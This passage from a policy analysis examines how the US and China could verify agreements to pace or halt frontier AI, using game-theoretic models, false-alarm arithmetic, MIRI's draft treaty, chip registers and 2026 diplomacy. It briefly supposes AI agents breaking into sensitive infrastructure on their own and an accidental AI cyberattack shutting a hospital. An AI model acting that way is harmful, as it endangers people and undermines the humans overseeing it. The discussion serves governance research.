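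The other is for control of the technology to be worth less. If it is worth 2 instead of 4, a breakout and a mutual pause are both worth 1.6. If the rival advances, pausing is worth 0.6 and racing only 0.4. Whatever its rival does, a country with these values does at least as well by pausing, so it hardly needs an agreement.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) explores how self-interest could lead two states to a moratorium on superintelligence. One outcome in its model is a "safe loss", in which the rival wins but the losing state remains safe. The more likely a government thinks a safe loss is, the less it has to fear from pausing.

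*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the opposite assumption, that the loser of an AGI race ends up with almost nothing. It contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which waiting keeps both sides alive. If a first strike has a 10 percent chance of disarming the enemy, it makes sense only when the prize is worth at least nine times the damage from retaliation, ignoring any losses from the attack itself. More destructive weapons therefore make a first strike less attractive. In the AGI race, greater danger doesn't make waiting safe, because the follower cannot retaliate after it loses and also suffers if the leader's AI goes wrong.

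Whether a promise to stop advanced AI is self-enforcing thus depends on what governments expect to happen if they lose. More modest promises depend less on those expectations. Two governments can agree to warn each other of accidents, because each would usually want its rival to know that an accident was not an attack. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 is meant to allow such warnings. Governments can also promise not to publish the weights of models that help people make biological weapons, since others would notice a public release and it could endanger the country that made it. And they can promise to give up something they no longer want, as Russia and the United States did with surplus nuclear warheads in 2002.

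Governments can make larger promises easier to keep by reducing what a breakout would achieve. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose deterring conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance as an alternative to threats of preventive war. A country can strengthen its own networks and power supplies without checking anyone else's. But resilience would not remove the temptation to be the first to build a superintelligence if such a system could overcome any defense.

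Even under a self-enforcing agreement, each side needs to verify that the other still sees the risks the same way. In RAND's model of competition over AGI, a state decides whether to speed up by weighing the perceived benefits of being first against the perceived risks. Two governments might sign because both consider superintelligence too dangerous to build. If one of them later came to believe that its engineers had solved the alignment problem, it would have a reason to start building in secret, and its rival might not notice the change.

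## What can be agreed when checking is partial?

A government that can't check everything can still sign an agreement if it can tolerate the violations it misses. Whether it can depends mostly on what it gives up by signing. If it promises to warn a rival about AI accidents and the rival secretly doesn't do the same, it is about as well off as it would have been without an agreement. If it halts its AI program and the rival secretly continues, it is much worse off than if it had never signed.

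### From incident warnings to a full halt

The table orders six possible agreements by how much checking they need, starting with the least.

| Agreement | What a violator gains | What others can see now | What a missed violation costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn each other of serious AI incidents | It avoids embarrassment and hides a weakness | Incidents that reach their own networks, but not accidents inside a foreign laboratory | Perhaps a crisis over an accident that looks like an attack |
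| Ban narrow uses, such as making biological weapons | A weapon that few states want, or savings on safeguards | How public models answer dangerous requests, but not secret government use | Possibly a great many deaths |
| Test models before release | An earlier and cheaper release | The released model, which others can test again | A dangerous model in public use until someone notices |
| Declare large training runs | Secrecy about its progress | Most very large data centers, but not what the chips compute | Surprise at how far the rival has got |
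| Limit the speed of AI-driven AI research | A lead that may feed on itself | Almost nothing from outside a company | Months of lost lead, or more |
| Halt frontier development | All the progress it makes while others stand still | Large sites, but not small ones or small experiments | Possibly a decisive defeat |

A ban on using AI to make biological weapons is among the easiest agreements to reach when checking is partial, even though a missed violation could be terrible. Most governments would give up nothing they want by signing, so a secret violation would leave them no more exposed than if they hadn't signed. They would still want to detect violations, but they don't need to be sure they can before they sign.

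Tests before release are fairly easy to check afterwards, because a rival can buy access to the released model and repeat them. But the tests don't cover models that a company uses only internally, including any that help to build their successors. Countries would also give up little by declaring their training runs, since they could still carry them out. The declarations would give inspectors a starting record to compare with satellite images and sales data, which would be useful if the countries later agreed on a limit.

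Dario Amodei's plan of September 2026 similarly ranks international agreements by feasibility. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls for embedded evaluators, common limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He regards the evaluators as the key to making any promise about pace verifiable. The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* lists his four levels of international agreement, from most to least feasible: a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses; testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body; a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves; and a substantial limit on the overall rate of development, or a pause.

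Amodei argues that each country gives up little strategic advantage by accepting a speed limit. He compares it to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other. The comparison holds for how much a rival gains from an undetected violation. Suppose two countries agree to develop AI at half speed for a year. A rival that secretly continues at full speed makes 12 months' progress instead of six, so it gains six months. If both had agreed to halt, the same rival would gain 12. A rival that exceeds the half-speed limit by a fifth gains only about five weeks. These figures assume that research doesn't speed itself up, but Amodei fears it is starting to.

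The comparison is much weaker for detection. Satellites could count missile silos, but they can't measure the speed of research, and even METR's evaluators, working with Anthropic's own data, could only roughly measure its recent acceleration. A halt would be easier to check, because it is much easier for inspectors to tell whether a chip is switched off than whether it is doing permitted research. A speed limit therefore makes missed violations less damaging but more likely.

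### What to do when an alarm may be false

Suppose an agreement covers 1,000 companies and 10 percent of them cheat. A monitor catches 90 percent of the cheaters and wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest companies.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 cheats | 90 | 10 |
| 900 honest companies | 45 | 855 |

Of the 135 flagged companies, 90 are cheating, so two-thirds of the flags are correct. The monitor rarely flags an honest company, but a third of the flags are still wrong because there are nine times as many honest companies as cheats. If only 1 percent of the companies cheated, about 15 percent of the flags would be correct.

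Now suppose every flagged company automatically pays a fine of $100 million. A cheat pays $90 million on average and an honest company $5 million. Suppose instead that inspectors visit each flagged company first, and only the companies they confirm as cheats are fined. If the visits are as accurate as the monitor and make independent mistakes, they confirm 81 of the 90 cheats and wrongly confirm about two of the 45 honest companies. A cheat now pays $81 million on average and an honest company only $250,000. The visits reduce the average fine by 95 percent for honest companies but by only 10 percent for cheats, so most of the deterrent remains.

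Following up on flags matters even more between two countries, where the usual penalty for a violation is that the other side resumes development. Suppose two honest countries check each other every month with the same 5 percent rate of false alarms, and any flag ends the agreement. The agreement then has a 29 percent chance of lasting a year. If a flag ends it only after an independent inspection confirms the violation, the chance is 94 percent.

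The second check has to use a different method from the first. An analyst who looks again at the same satellite image will probably make the same mistake, while an inspector who enters the building may find that it is a cold store. A visit also takes up part of the response window. The 90 percent figure would be hard to establish, because real cheats would look for whatever the monitor is worst at detecting.

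False alarms are a greater problem in a search for secret sites. If 10 of 20,000 data centers are secret and the monitor is as accurate as before, it flags nine of them along with about 1,000 innocent ones. Inspectors would visit more than 100 innocent sites for each secret one they found. A country that could visit 1,000 sites might find that worthwhile, but automatic penalties would be unreasonable because nearly all the flagged sites would be innocent.

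### MIRI's draft treaty

The draft treaty for a halt by Scher and colleagues, which MIRI published in November 2025, would ban any training run above 10^24 operations. DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model, took about three times that much, so the limit would forbid companies from repeating training runs as large as some they have already done. Existing models would remain in use, since nobody could recall those with public weights, but developers could not train them further with more than 10^23 operations.

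Training runs using between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need permission. The developer would report all its code and data in advance, and on-site inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list. Anyone could train a model without permission using fewer than 10^22 operations, a total that 16 H100s could reach in about a week.

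To enforce these limits, governments would have to bring every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities within 120 days. In 2025, that many chips cost about $500,000. Large data centers could stay in place under their current owners, while owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely. Each government would submit a register of its chips with serial numbers, update it every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified that they had been destroyed.

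Monitoring would then be continuous, with inspectors, cameras, power measurements and repeated computations. Scher and colleagues add a rule that if a technical body decides the available methods can't show what a set of chips is doing, the owner has to switch them off. Chip factories that inspectors can't track would likewise have to stop making AI chips. These rules make partial verification much more workable, because the parties can rely on the agreement without waiting for better equipment. However, owners might lose legitimate uses of their chips for years.

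The draft would also ban research that makes dangerous AI easier to build. Scher and colleagues point out that a single innovation can match years of ordinary progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed about sevenfold. Governments would check the ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. They could also use the approved list of techniques, because an unfamiliar method in a training run would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

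A council made up at first of the United States and China would run the agreement, and either country could veto the technical body's decisions. The council would also approve inspections of suspected sites, and it could act only by consensus. These rules seem to let either government block an inspection of itself, which would leave the other to rely on its own intelligence gathering. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to continue that work.

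Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting the offender's project. Countries that refused to join would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. The parties would treat any unauthorized development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so they would not have to prove a rival's intentions. This rule makes a false alarm more dangerous, so a process for settling disputes would come before any forceful response.

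Scher and colleagues believe the draft would have been technically sufficient when they wrote it, but acknowledge that no government was ready to adopt it. They also warn that it covers training much better than use. If a model already existed that could do catastrophic harm or take over much of AI research, governments would have to control how people ran it, which would be more intrusive.

### Who would do the checking, and for whom?

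An agreement like this would let foreign officials see almost everything an AI company does. Inspectors could not take data out of a facility, and sensitive sites might get more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. But the technical body would share information about declared training runs with both the US and Chinese governments. Scher and colleagues accept that secrets might leak and that governments could misuse the surveillance.

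They answer that the present course is worse, because a superintelligence that obeyed its makers could give perhaps one to ten people unrivaled power. That is a good argument for people who expect such a system soon, but those who doubt that anyone can build one, or expect it to take decades, would have to accept real surveillance now to prevent a concentration of power that may never happen.

Other countries separately object that Washington and Beijing could agree to disable their data centers. The draft's monitoring methods include features that would let the council switch off chips remotely if it couldn't verify compliance. These countries would gain some protection from a race they couldn't win, but they would depend on Washington and Beijing for any service that ran on those chips.

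Amodei's plan raises the same question of power among companies. The Times of Israel reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects that the plan would let a few leading laboratories in one country set the standards and the pace for everyone, with a waiver from antitrust law. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Amodei's own company is winning the race and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026), a conservative opinion column in The Blaze, adds that large companies can absorb the costs of regulation more easily than new ones.

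The Blaze also warns that an international agreement could bring in foreign limits on what AI systems may say. The seriousness of this risk depends on the agreement. Inspectors can enforce a limit on chips or operations without considering what any model says. A common test before release, however, requires governments to decide which answers are dangerous. Such a test is less intrusive than a chip inventory but gives governments more control over content.

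Most of these objections concern who controls the checks. Governments could address some of them by letting more countries onto the council, or by putting limits into law instead of leaving them to the companies. In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would require embedded evaluators and set speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). He also called a pause "infeasible and undesirable," partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

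### Making missed violations easier to survive

A country can hold chips and trained staff in reserve so that it can restart quickly. If a rival can catch up in 12 months and inspectors take 10 months to notice cheating, cutting the restart time from three months to one lets the country respond just in time. In Gan's game, this reserve would lengthen the response window from nine months to 11, and the lowest rate of monitoring that deters a breakout would fall from 0.043 to 0.035 findings a month.

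But the rival can use its own reserve for a breakout. Scher and colleagues would therefore instead let the council cap how many AI chips the world makes each year. They considered also dismantling existing chips and factories, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but decided against it to preserve the benefits of today's AI. A reserve suits a leader mainly worried about a slow, secret program, while a cap gives better protection against a rival that openly leaves the agreement and races.

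Short terms are another hedge against cheating. If the follower needs 12 months to catch up, the leader can agree to a six-month halt with almost no monitoring, because even a follower that cheats from the first day will still be behind when the halt expires. The leader needs good evidence only when it considers renewing, because the gains from undetected cheating can add up over successive terms. Short terms protect the follower much less, because it has no lead and falls further behind if the leader cheats. Each expiry date also gives both countries a reason to prepare for a race.

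Scher and colleagues would let the head of the technical body lower a computing limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The technical body could then act on uncertain evidence, because a mistaken restriction would soon end. For the agreement as a whole, Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades and end only when, for example, researchers had a record of solving alignment problems over many years.

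A right to resume protects a country that discovers cheating, but somebody has to decide when it applies. If a single suspected violation is enough to trigger it, false alarms will end the agreement, but if both sides must agree that a violation happened, the violator can refuse. A workable rule might let a country resume part of its program if its rival blocked an inspection for more than a set number of weeks. Blocking an inspection doesn't prove cheating, as Iraq showed, so a limited response would be safer than a full restart.

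### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

So far, the United States and China have agreed only to items at the top of the table. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence," the Trump administration's preferred term, but the Chinese foreign ministry continued to call it AI (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

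Even an incident channel needs some verification. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, asks how either government would assure the other that a break-in to sensitive infrastructure by AI agents wasn't a deliberate attack. A government could say over the channel that the agents had acted on their own, but a government that had ordered the attack would say the same. To be convincing, it would probably have to share records of the agents' instructions.

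It would also have to know about the incident itself. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that both countries would first need to make their major AI companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and probably assign technical staff to the work. An accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital might cross that threshold, according to Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution.

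On November 10, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he warned against illusions about their differences. Exchanging practices would commit the two countries to much less than Amodei's second level, because neither would have to test anything or show the other its results.

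Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He left the scope unclear, speaking at one point of "any military decisions" and at another of major operations. In a statement quoted by Rediff (2026), the Chinese news agency Xinhua described Xi's position more generally, as a call to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

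A promise that an officer will review every strike would be very hard to check. A drone strike looks the same from outside whether an officer considered it for ten minutes, approved it in a second or never saw it. An army could gain speed by leaving the officer out, and its rival might not find out until a war had begun. The promise may still be useful if both governments fear that their own systems could start a war by mistake, because each would then have its own reason to keep it.

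Neither government has announced any way to verify what they agreed in September or November. This hardly matters for the dialogue, since each side can see whether the other turns up. But for incident warnings and human control of weapons, each has to take the other's word or rely on its own intelligence gathering.

Both governments also resist anything that would slow them down. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Calling for coordination on safety is not an offer to slow down, and China is still building up its own supply of AI chips. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.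 VOA reports that he thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could allow.

American chip policy could also make a later agreement harder to verify. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Nvidia's H200 remained the best chip China could buy under license, but Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few while developing their own. The restrictions may preserve the American lead, which would give Washington more time to respond to a breakout. But as Chinese companies turn to domestic chips, American sales records will cover a smaller share of China's chips.

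Inside the United States, the government has relied on companies' promises. On September 29, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding," but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

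An external auditor free to publish unwelcome findings could give the accord more substance than the promises between Washington and Beijing have. Elham Tabassi of Brookings makes a similar point about the embedded evaluators in the Associated Press article that The Times of Israel republished, saying that the arrangement will remain under the companies' control until they make firm commitments public. But Beijing would have as much reason to doubt the auditors as it has to doubt METR.

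Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Chan thinks an arms-control treaty for AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future. A more modest next step would be to define what counts as an incident and require companies in both countries to report incidents. Neither government would need the other's inspectors to do this.

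## What happens when verification arrives late?

Verification can be late in three ways. Two governments may want an agreement before engineers have finished the equipment for checking it. The equipment may be ready only after companies have bought huge numbers of chips that nobody recorded. Or inspectors may find a breakout only after it has succeeded. More money and engineers can shorten the wait for equipment, but they help much less with chips that have already disappeared, and not at all with a breakout that is already decisive.

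### Waiting for the equipment

Estimates of the wait differ mostly because they concern different equipment. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander writes that devices for monitoring data centers would take one to two years to prepare. Harack and colleagues estimate a few years for a full system of checks on what data centers compute. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop features inside the chips, and another four years before enough of the new chips are in use, or five and a half to eight years in total.

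Koopmanschap and Barten warn that legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes could delay verification before technical limits do.

Governments can make an agreement before the verification equipment is ready, but its absence changes what they can agree to. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, expects that a reliable international agreement made today would need large-scale inspections or the closure of data centers. A closed data center is much easier to check than one doing permitted work. IFP writes that without better tools, "pacing" AI development could become a euphemism for pausing it.

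### Chips that nobody recorded

Every month without a register adds chips that inspectors would later have to trace. According to Alexander, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate that investigators could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, mostly from their size and power use and from customer records. If that share applied to the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count, about 300,000 would stay hidden. If the stock then grew 2.5-fold a year, as sales have, and investigators still missed 1.5 percent, 1.9 million chips would be hidden two years later.

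The 98.5 percent figure looks optimistic for China, because inspectors would depend on the Chinese government to declare the smuggled chips. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the AI Futures Project says that many of its team had different intuitions about covert projects and that it still has "substantial uncertainty."

Hidden chips also become more useful over time, because training methods improve. IFP thinks training efficiency may be rising at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a site with 10,000 hidden chips could do next year what takes 100,000 today. A monitoring device finished in 2029 would work well on the chips it was attached to, but it would not help find the hidden ones.

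### The agreement clock

A finding can come too late even when inspectors work as fast as they promised. Gan shows how this could happen during a pause in which both countries stop capability research, as agreed, but continue to install chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so each country's capacity for research doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating later therefore catches up faster, because it has more chips to close the same gap.

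In Gan's agreement game, monitoring has to be frequent enough to deter a breakout and cheap enough for both countries to pay for. Catch-up time, less the time the leader needs to restart, sets the response window, and a shorter window requires more frequent findings. In the example used earlier, these figures follow:

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time in months | Findings a month needed to deter | Each country's payoff after paying for them |
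|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0 to each country, so at month 24 both would rather race than accept enough monitoring. The most monitoring they will accept produces 0.0556 findings a month, which deters a breakout only while the response window is at least 6.89 months. Catch-up time drops below that at month 18.9, and cooperation fails. Gan calls this the agreement clock.

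A detection deadline that suits the first day of a pause can be useless a year later. Suppose the agreement requires inspectors to detect any breakout within 12 months. The follower starts cheating at month 12 of the pause, and inspectors catch it ten months later. They have met the deadline, but the follower overtook the leader 8.6 months after it started cheating. Negotiators could avoid this by agreeing on a deadline that gets shorter as the pause goes on.

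In the example, if two governments pause first and then spend two years installing monitoring devices, the devices arrive five months after cooperation has failed. The devices could still rescue the agreement by making monitoring cheaper. At half the cost, the countries need a window of only 3.45 months, and at month 24 they still have 5.7 months. But something other than deterrence would have to hold the agreement together for those five months.

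### What moves the date

The last month in which cooperation works depends heavily on the inputs:

| Change to Gan's example | Last month of cooperation |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
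| The follower relies half as much on copying | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Cannot start |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

If monitoring costs half as much, the limit is 31.8 months because Gan's pause lasts 36 months. After 31.8 months, the pause would end before a cheater could catch up.

Matched safety research makes the pause itself less dangerous. In Gan's simulation, a follower that does as much safety research as the leader lowers the chance of catastrophe in a 36-month pause by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 percent. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10 percent risk in the game. Cooperation is then worth 2.6 instead of 2.5, so cheating is less tempting and both countries will pay for more monitoring. The benefit remains as long as checking the safety research adds less than 27 percent to the cost of monitoring.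 That may be difficult, because research is much harder to check than chips.

Near equals have less time from the start. A follower with as much compute as the leader needs 4.4 months to catch up, which is too short for an agreement to start at the normal cost. Halving the cost would let one start, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

If the countries are also equally capable, any secret progress puts the cheater ahead. No amount of monitoring can prevent that, so an agreement is possible only if a small lead isn't decisive. Cooperation lasts until month 12.4 if a breakout requires as much progress as a full-speed program makes in its first 12 months, but it can't start if six months' worth is enough.

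### How much the dates can bear

Gan states that growing compute creates a deadline for cooperation, but that the date depends on the payoffs chosen for the model. If both governments valued control of the technology at 5 instead of 4, the shortest workable window would rise from 6.9 to 8.1 months, and cooperation would end around month 14 instead of month 18.9. Nobody knows what value Washington or Beijing would assign, so neither date can be used to estimate how long a real treaty would last.

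In the example, passing the paused leader also counts as decisive. But in Gan's simulation, the leader waits out the whole pause and still finishes first, at month 39.6. If only finishing first counts, there is no need to deter the follower.

Somebody would still have to deter the leader, because it could use a secret program to finish early. Gan gives a formula for a breakout that must cover the whole 18-month route to the final level. Applied to the leader alone, the formula implies that cooperation ends at month 22.8. Changing what counts as decisive therefore changes which country the deadline applies to, but doesn't remove the deadline.

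With the scenario's own, much higher risks, the leader's threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months, and by month 10.4 the response window is too short for the monitoring the countries would pay for. The agreement is therefore feasible only for the just over four months between those dates. Before then, the countries would need a reason other than fear of a restart to keep the pause.

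### What limiting chip growth would change

Slower chip growth would slow the growth of the follower's research capacity. At half the assumed rate, that capacity would take twice as long to reach any given level. In Gan's equations, catch-up time would then stay above 6.89 months until after month 37, when the 36-month pause would already be over. If chip growth stopped completely, only better algorithms would add to the follower's capacity. This supports the proposal by Scher and colleagues to let a treaty council cap the number of AI chips the world makes each year, though a cap would also leave fewer chips for ordinary AI services.

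Limiting the chips that a secret program can use may be enough. Gan assumes that a cheating follower can draw on research capacity that grows with the whole country's compute. But if inspectors follow every new chip from the factory into a monitored data center, a secret program has only the old chips that nobody found.

Suppose the unmonitored chips are 1.5 percent of the follower's compute. Under Gan's square-root rule, the follower's own research would run at about 12 percent of normal speed. In the simple version of the catch-up formula, it would need about 26 months to catch up instead of 12, and adding monitored chips wouldn't shorten that time. Even 26 months is probably too low, because the formula assumes that the follower can copy the leader's work without using any chips. A government could still expel the inspectors and seize the monitored chips, but its rival would know the same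 day.

### Plan A as a timetable

The AI Futures Project released its scenario on July 9, 2026, in an essay first shared with the news site Axios (*First look*, 2026). The group's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not stepped in.

The two governments agree in 2029. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centers that the other side's auditors can enter. Companies keep training better models in the early 2030s, under a ceiling on capability that both governments raise together. In 2035 they pause at the level of top human experts and use those systems to work on alignment, then restart in 2040.

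Each stage needs a different verification tool to be ready. If monitoring devices take one to two years, their makers have to start in earnest by 2027 or 2028. Otherwise the agreement will begin with only inspectors and cameras. Features inside chips take longer. If work on them began in early 2027, by Ansari's figures they would be in wide use between mid-2032 and early 2035, just in time for the pause. If work began only after the agreement, they could arrive as late as 2037.

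The five-year pause is more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's example. Alexander also thinks the deal can't last forever, but he has a much longer period in mind. He considers political breakdown the biggest danger and notes that the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. He also expects better chips and algorithms to put dangerous AI within reach of small sites after a few decades. He reports an estimate that the hidden 1.5 percent of chips would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage.

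In Gan's example, a rival with growing research capacity could match a paused leader in 19 months. Plan A's estimate of a decade is for a different case, in which a small, fixed stock of hidden chips produces something far beyond the leader. The decade is the better guide if inspectors control the supply of new chips from 2029. If they don't, the hidden stock grows, and the pause starts to resemble Gan's example. Plan A therefore depends more on tracking new chips in time than on having the best monitoring devices.

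### Crude checks and short terms

Governments that want an agreement before verification equipment is ready can start with crude measures. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes disconnecting the fast cables between server racks, which carry about 400 gigabytes a second, and replacing them with connections that run at ordinary internet speeds of about 100 megabytes a second. Developers could instead attach simple taps to the cables to show that traffic stays below 100 kilobytes a second, which is enough for the text that AI agents produce.

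A one-terabyte model passes from rack to rack in 2.5 seconds at 400 gigabytes a second, nearly three hours at 100 megabytes a second, and almost four months at 100 kilobytes a second. A limit of 100 megabytes a second wouldn't by itself stop the training methods that startups have used across continents. A model with 10 billion parameters takes up about 20 gigabytes, which would pass in about three minutes at that speed, and those startups exchanged data only every 38 minutes. At 100 kilobytes a second, one exchange would take more than two days.

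Crude checks raise the cost of monitoring because they cause more disruption and expose more secrets. In Gan's example, doubling that cost makes an agreement impossible, so governments would probably accept crude checks only if something had badly frightened them. Governments would also need a plan for replacing these checks with less intrusive ones.

Short terms reduce the need for monitoring, but each successive term has to be shorter as time passes. In the example, the first term can last just under 12 months, the second under 8.6 months, and the third about 6.5 months.

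The nuclear record is also a warning about long treaty terms. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats START as perhaps the closest precedent for a treaty limiting AI, and notes that the Soviet Union collapsed before START's 15-year term ran out. The United States and Russia later renewed New START for five years, shortly before it expired, but Russia suspended its participation before the renewal ended.

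### Recording chips now

A chip register is the only measure that clearly becomes less effective the longer it is delayed. Suppose the world's stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year and a register includes only chips made after it opens. If it opened at the start of 2027, it would cover about 84 percent of the chips in existence at the start of 2029, while a register opened at that later date would cover none of them.

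Governments can start work on verification before they have a treaty, because the United States already wants to know where its exported chips go. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) argues that export controls are a chance to test methods that a later AI agreement could use. One method times how quickly a chip replies to trusted servers at known locations. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if a server gets a reply within five milliseconds of sending its request, the chip is at most 500 kilometers away from it. IFP wants chipmakers to track their customers and the Commerce Department to build a register from that information.

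A chip register kept only by the United States would miss chips made in China, and China would initially be unable to check it. But the records would already exist when they were needed for an agreement.

### Using a lead to buy time

IFP also wants the United States to extend its lead over China, which it puts at about eight months. It estimates that tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment could raise the American advantage in compute from 10-fold to well over 100-fold and add several months to the lead. Stopping Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models could add about seven more months. IFP thinks the lead could exceed two years in the best case.

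A longer lead gives the United States more time to build verification tools and to respond if China cheats, but it may also make China harder to deter. In Gan's game, each country expects half the control if they race, and cooperation ends at month 18.9. If the leader expects 55 percent instead, the follower has less to gain from the agreement and more to gain from cheating, and cooperation ends at month 10.8. At 60 percent, it ends at month 2.9.

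Alexander draws the opposite conclusion from the same imbalance. He expects China to accept Plan A partly because China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. He and Gan disagree because they assume different terms. Gan assumes that an agreement leaves each country with the share of control it would have had in a race, while Plan A gives both countries the same ceiling and gives everyone access to the resulting AI. A country that uses its lead to gain time may therefore have to give up some of that lead in the agreement.

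### The letter from the laboratories

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier," asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* explains that they are asking for the ability to slow down if necessary, not for a pause, since every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

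More than 1,200 people had signed when The Decoder reported on it, and IFP later counted over 1,300. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Their comments show that they agreed on little beyond the request. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the companies to design the mechanisms themselves before the government stepped in.

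### Paying for research early

IFP's report is the most detailed response to the letter. It leaves open whether slowing down would be worthwhile. Fist, Khan and colleagues nevertheless write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version for the blog Noahpinion, that their preferred way of pacing will be impossible without preparation now. By IFP's optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification.

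IFP proposes a consortium of companies, philanthropists and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. The consortium would decide what governments need to verify and by when, fund teams, and eventually build a fully verifiable data center. It would also give researchers access to hardware, because a single rack can cost over $3 million and a good test cluster can cost tens of millions. The National Science Foundation has allocated $1.5 billion over ten years to a program that could pay for some of the basic science.

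The most useful proposal may be a contest in which teams run real AI work on small clusters under mock agreements and win prizes for breaking the rules undetected or for proving that someone else broke them. This would address the lack of tests against determined evaders. IFP admits that no contest could match what a leading state's intelligence services would try. It also acknowledges that American involvement might make other governments trust the equipment less, but considers speed more important.

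Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two projects already under way. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot system that records network traffic on a rack of Nvidia H200s and recomputes samples of the work. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs racks of H100 servers as a testbed, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods and publishes the results, including failures.

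These are the builders' own descriptions, and a few racks are far smaller than a data center with 100,000 chips. Amodo says it now needs to know which claims companies and governments most want to verify, because some of the tools can verify only one claim.
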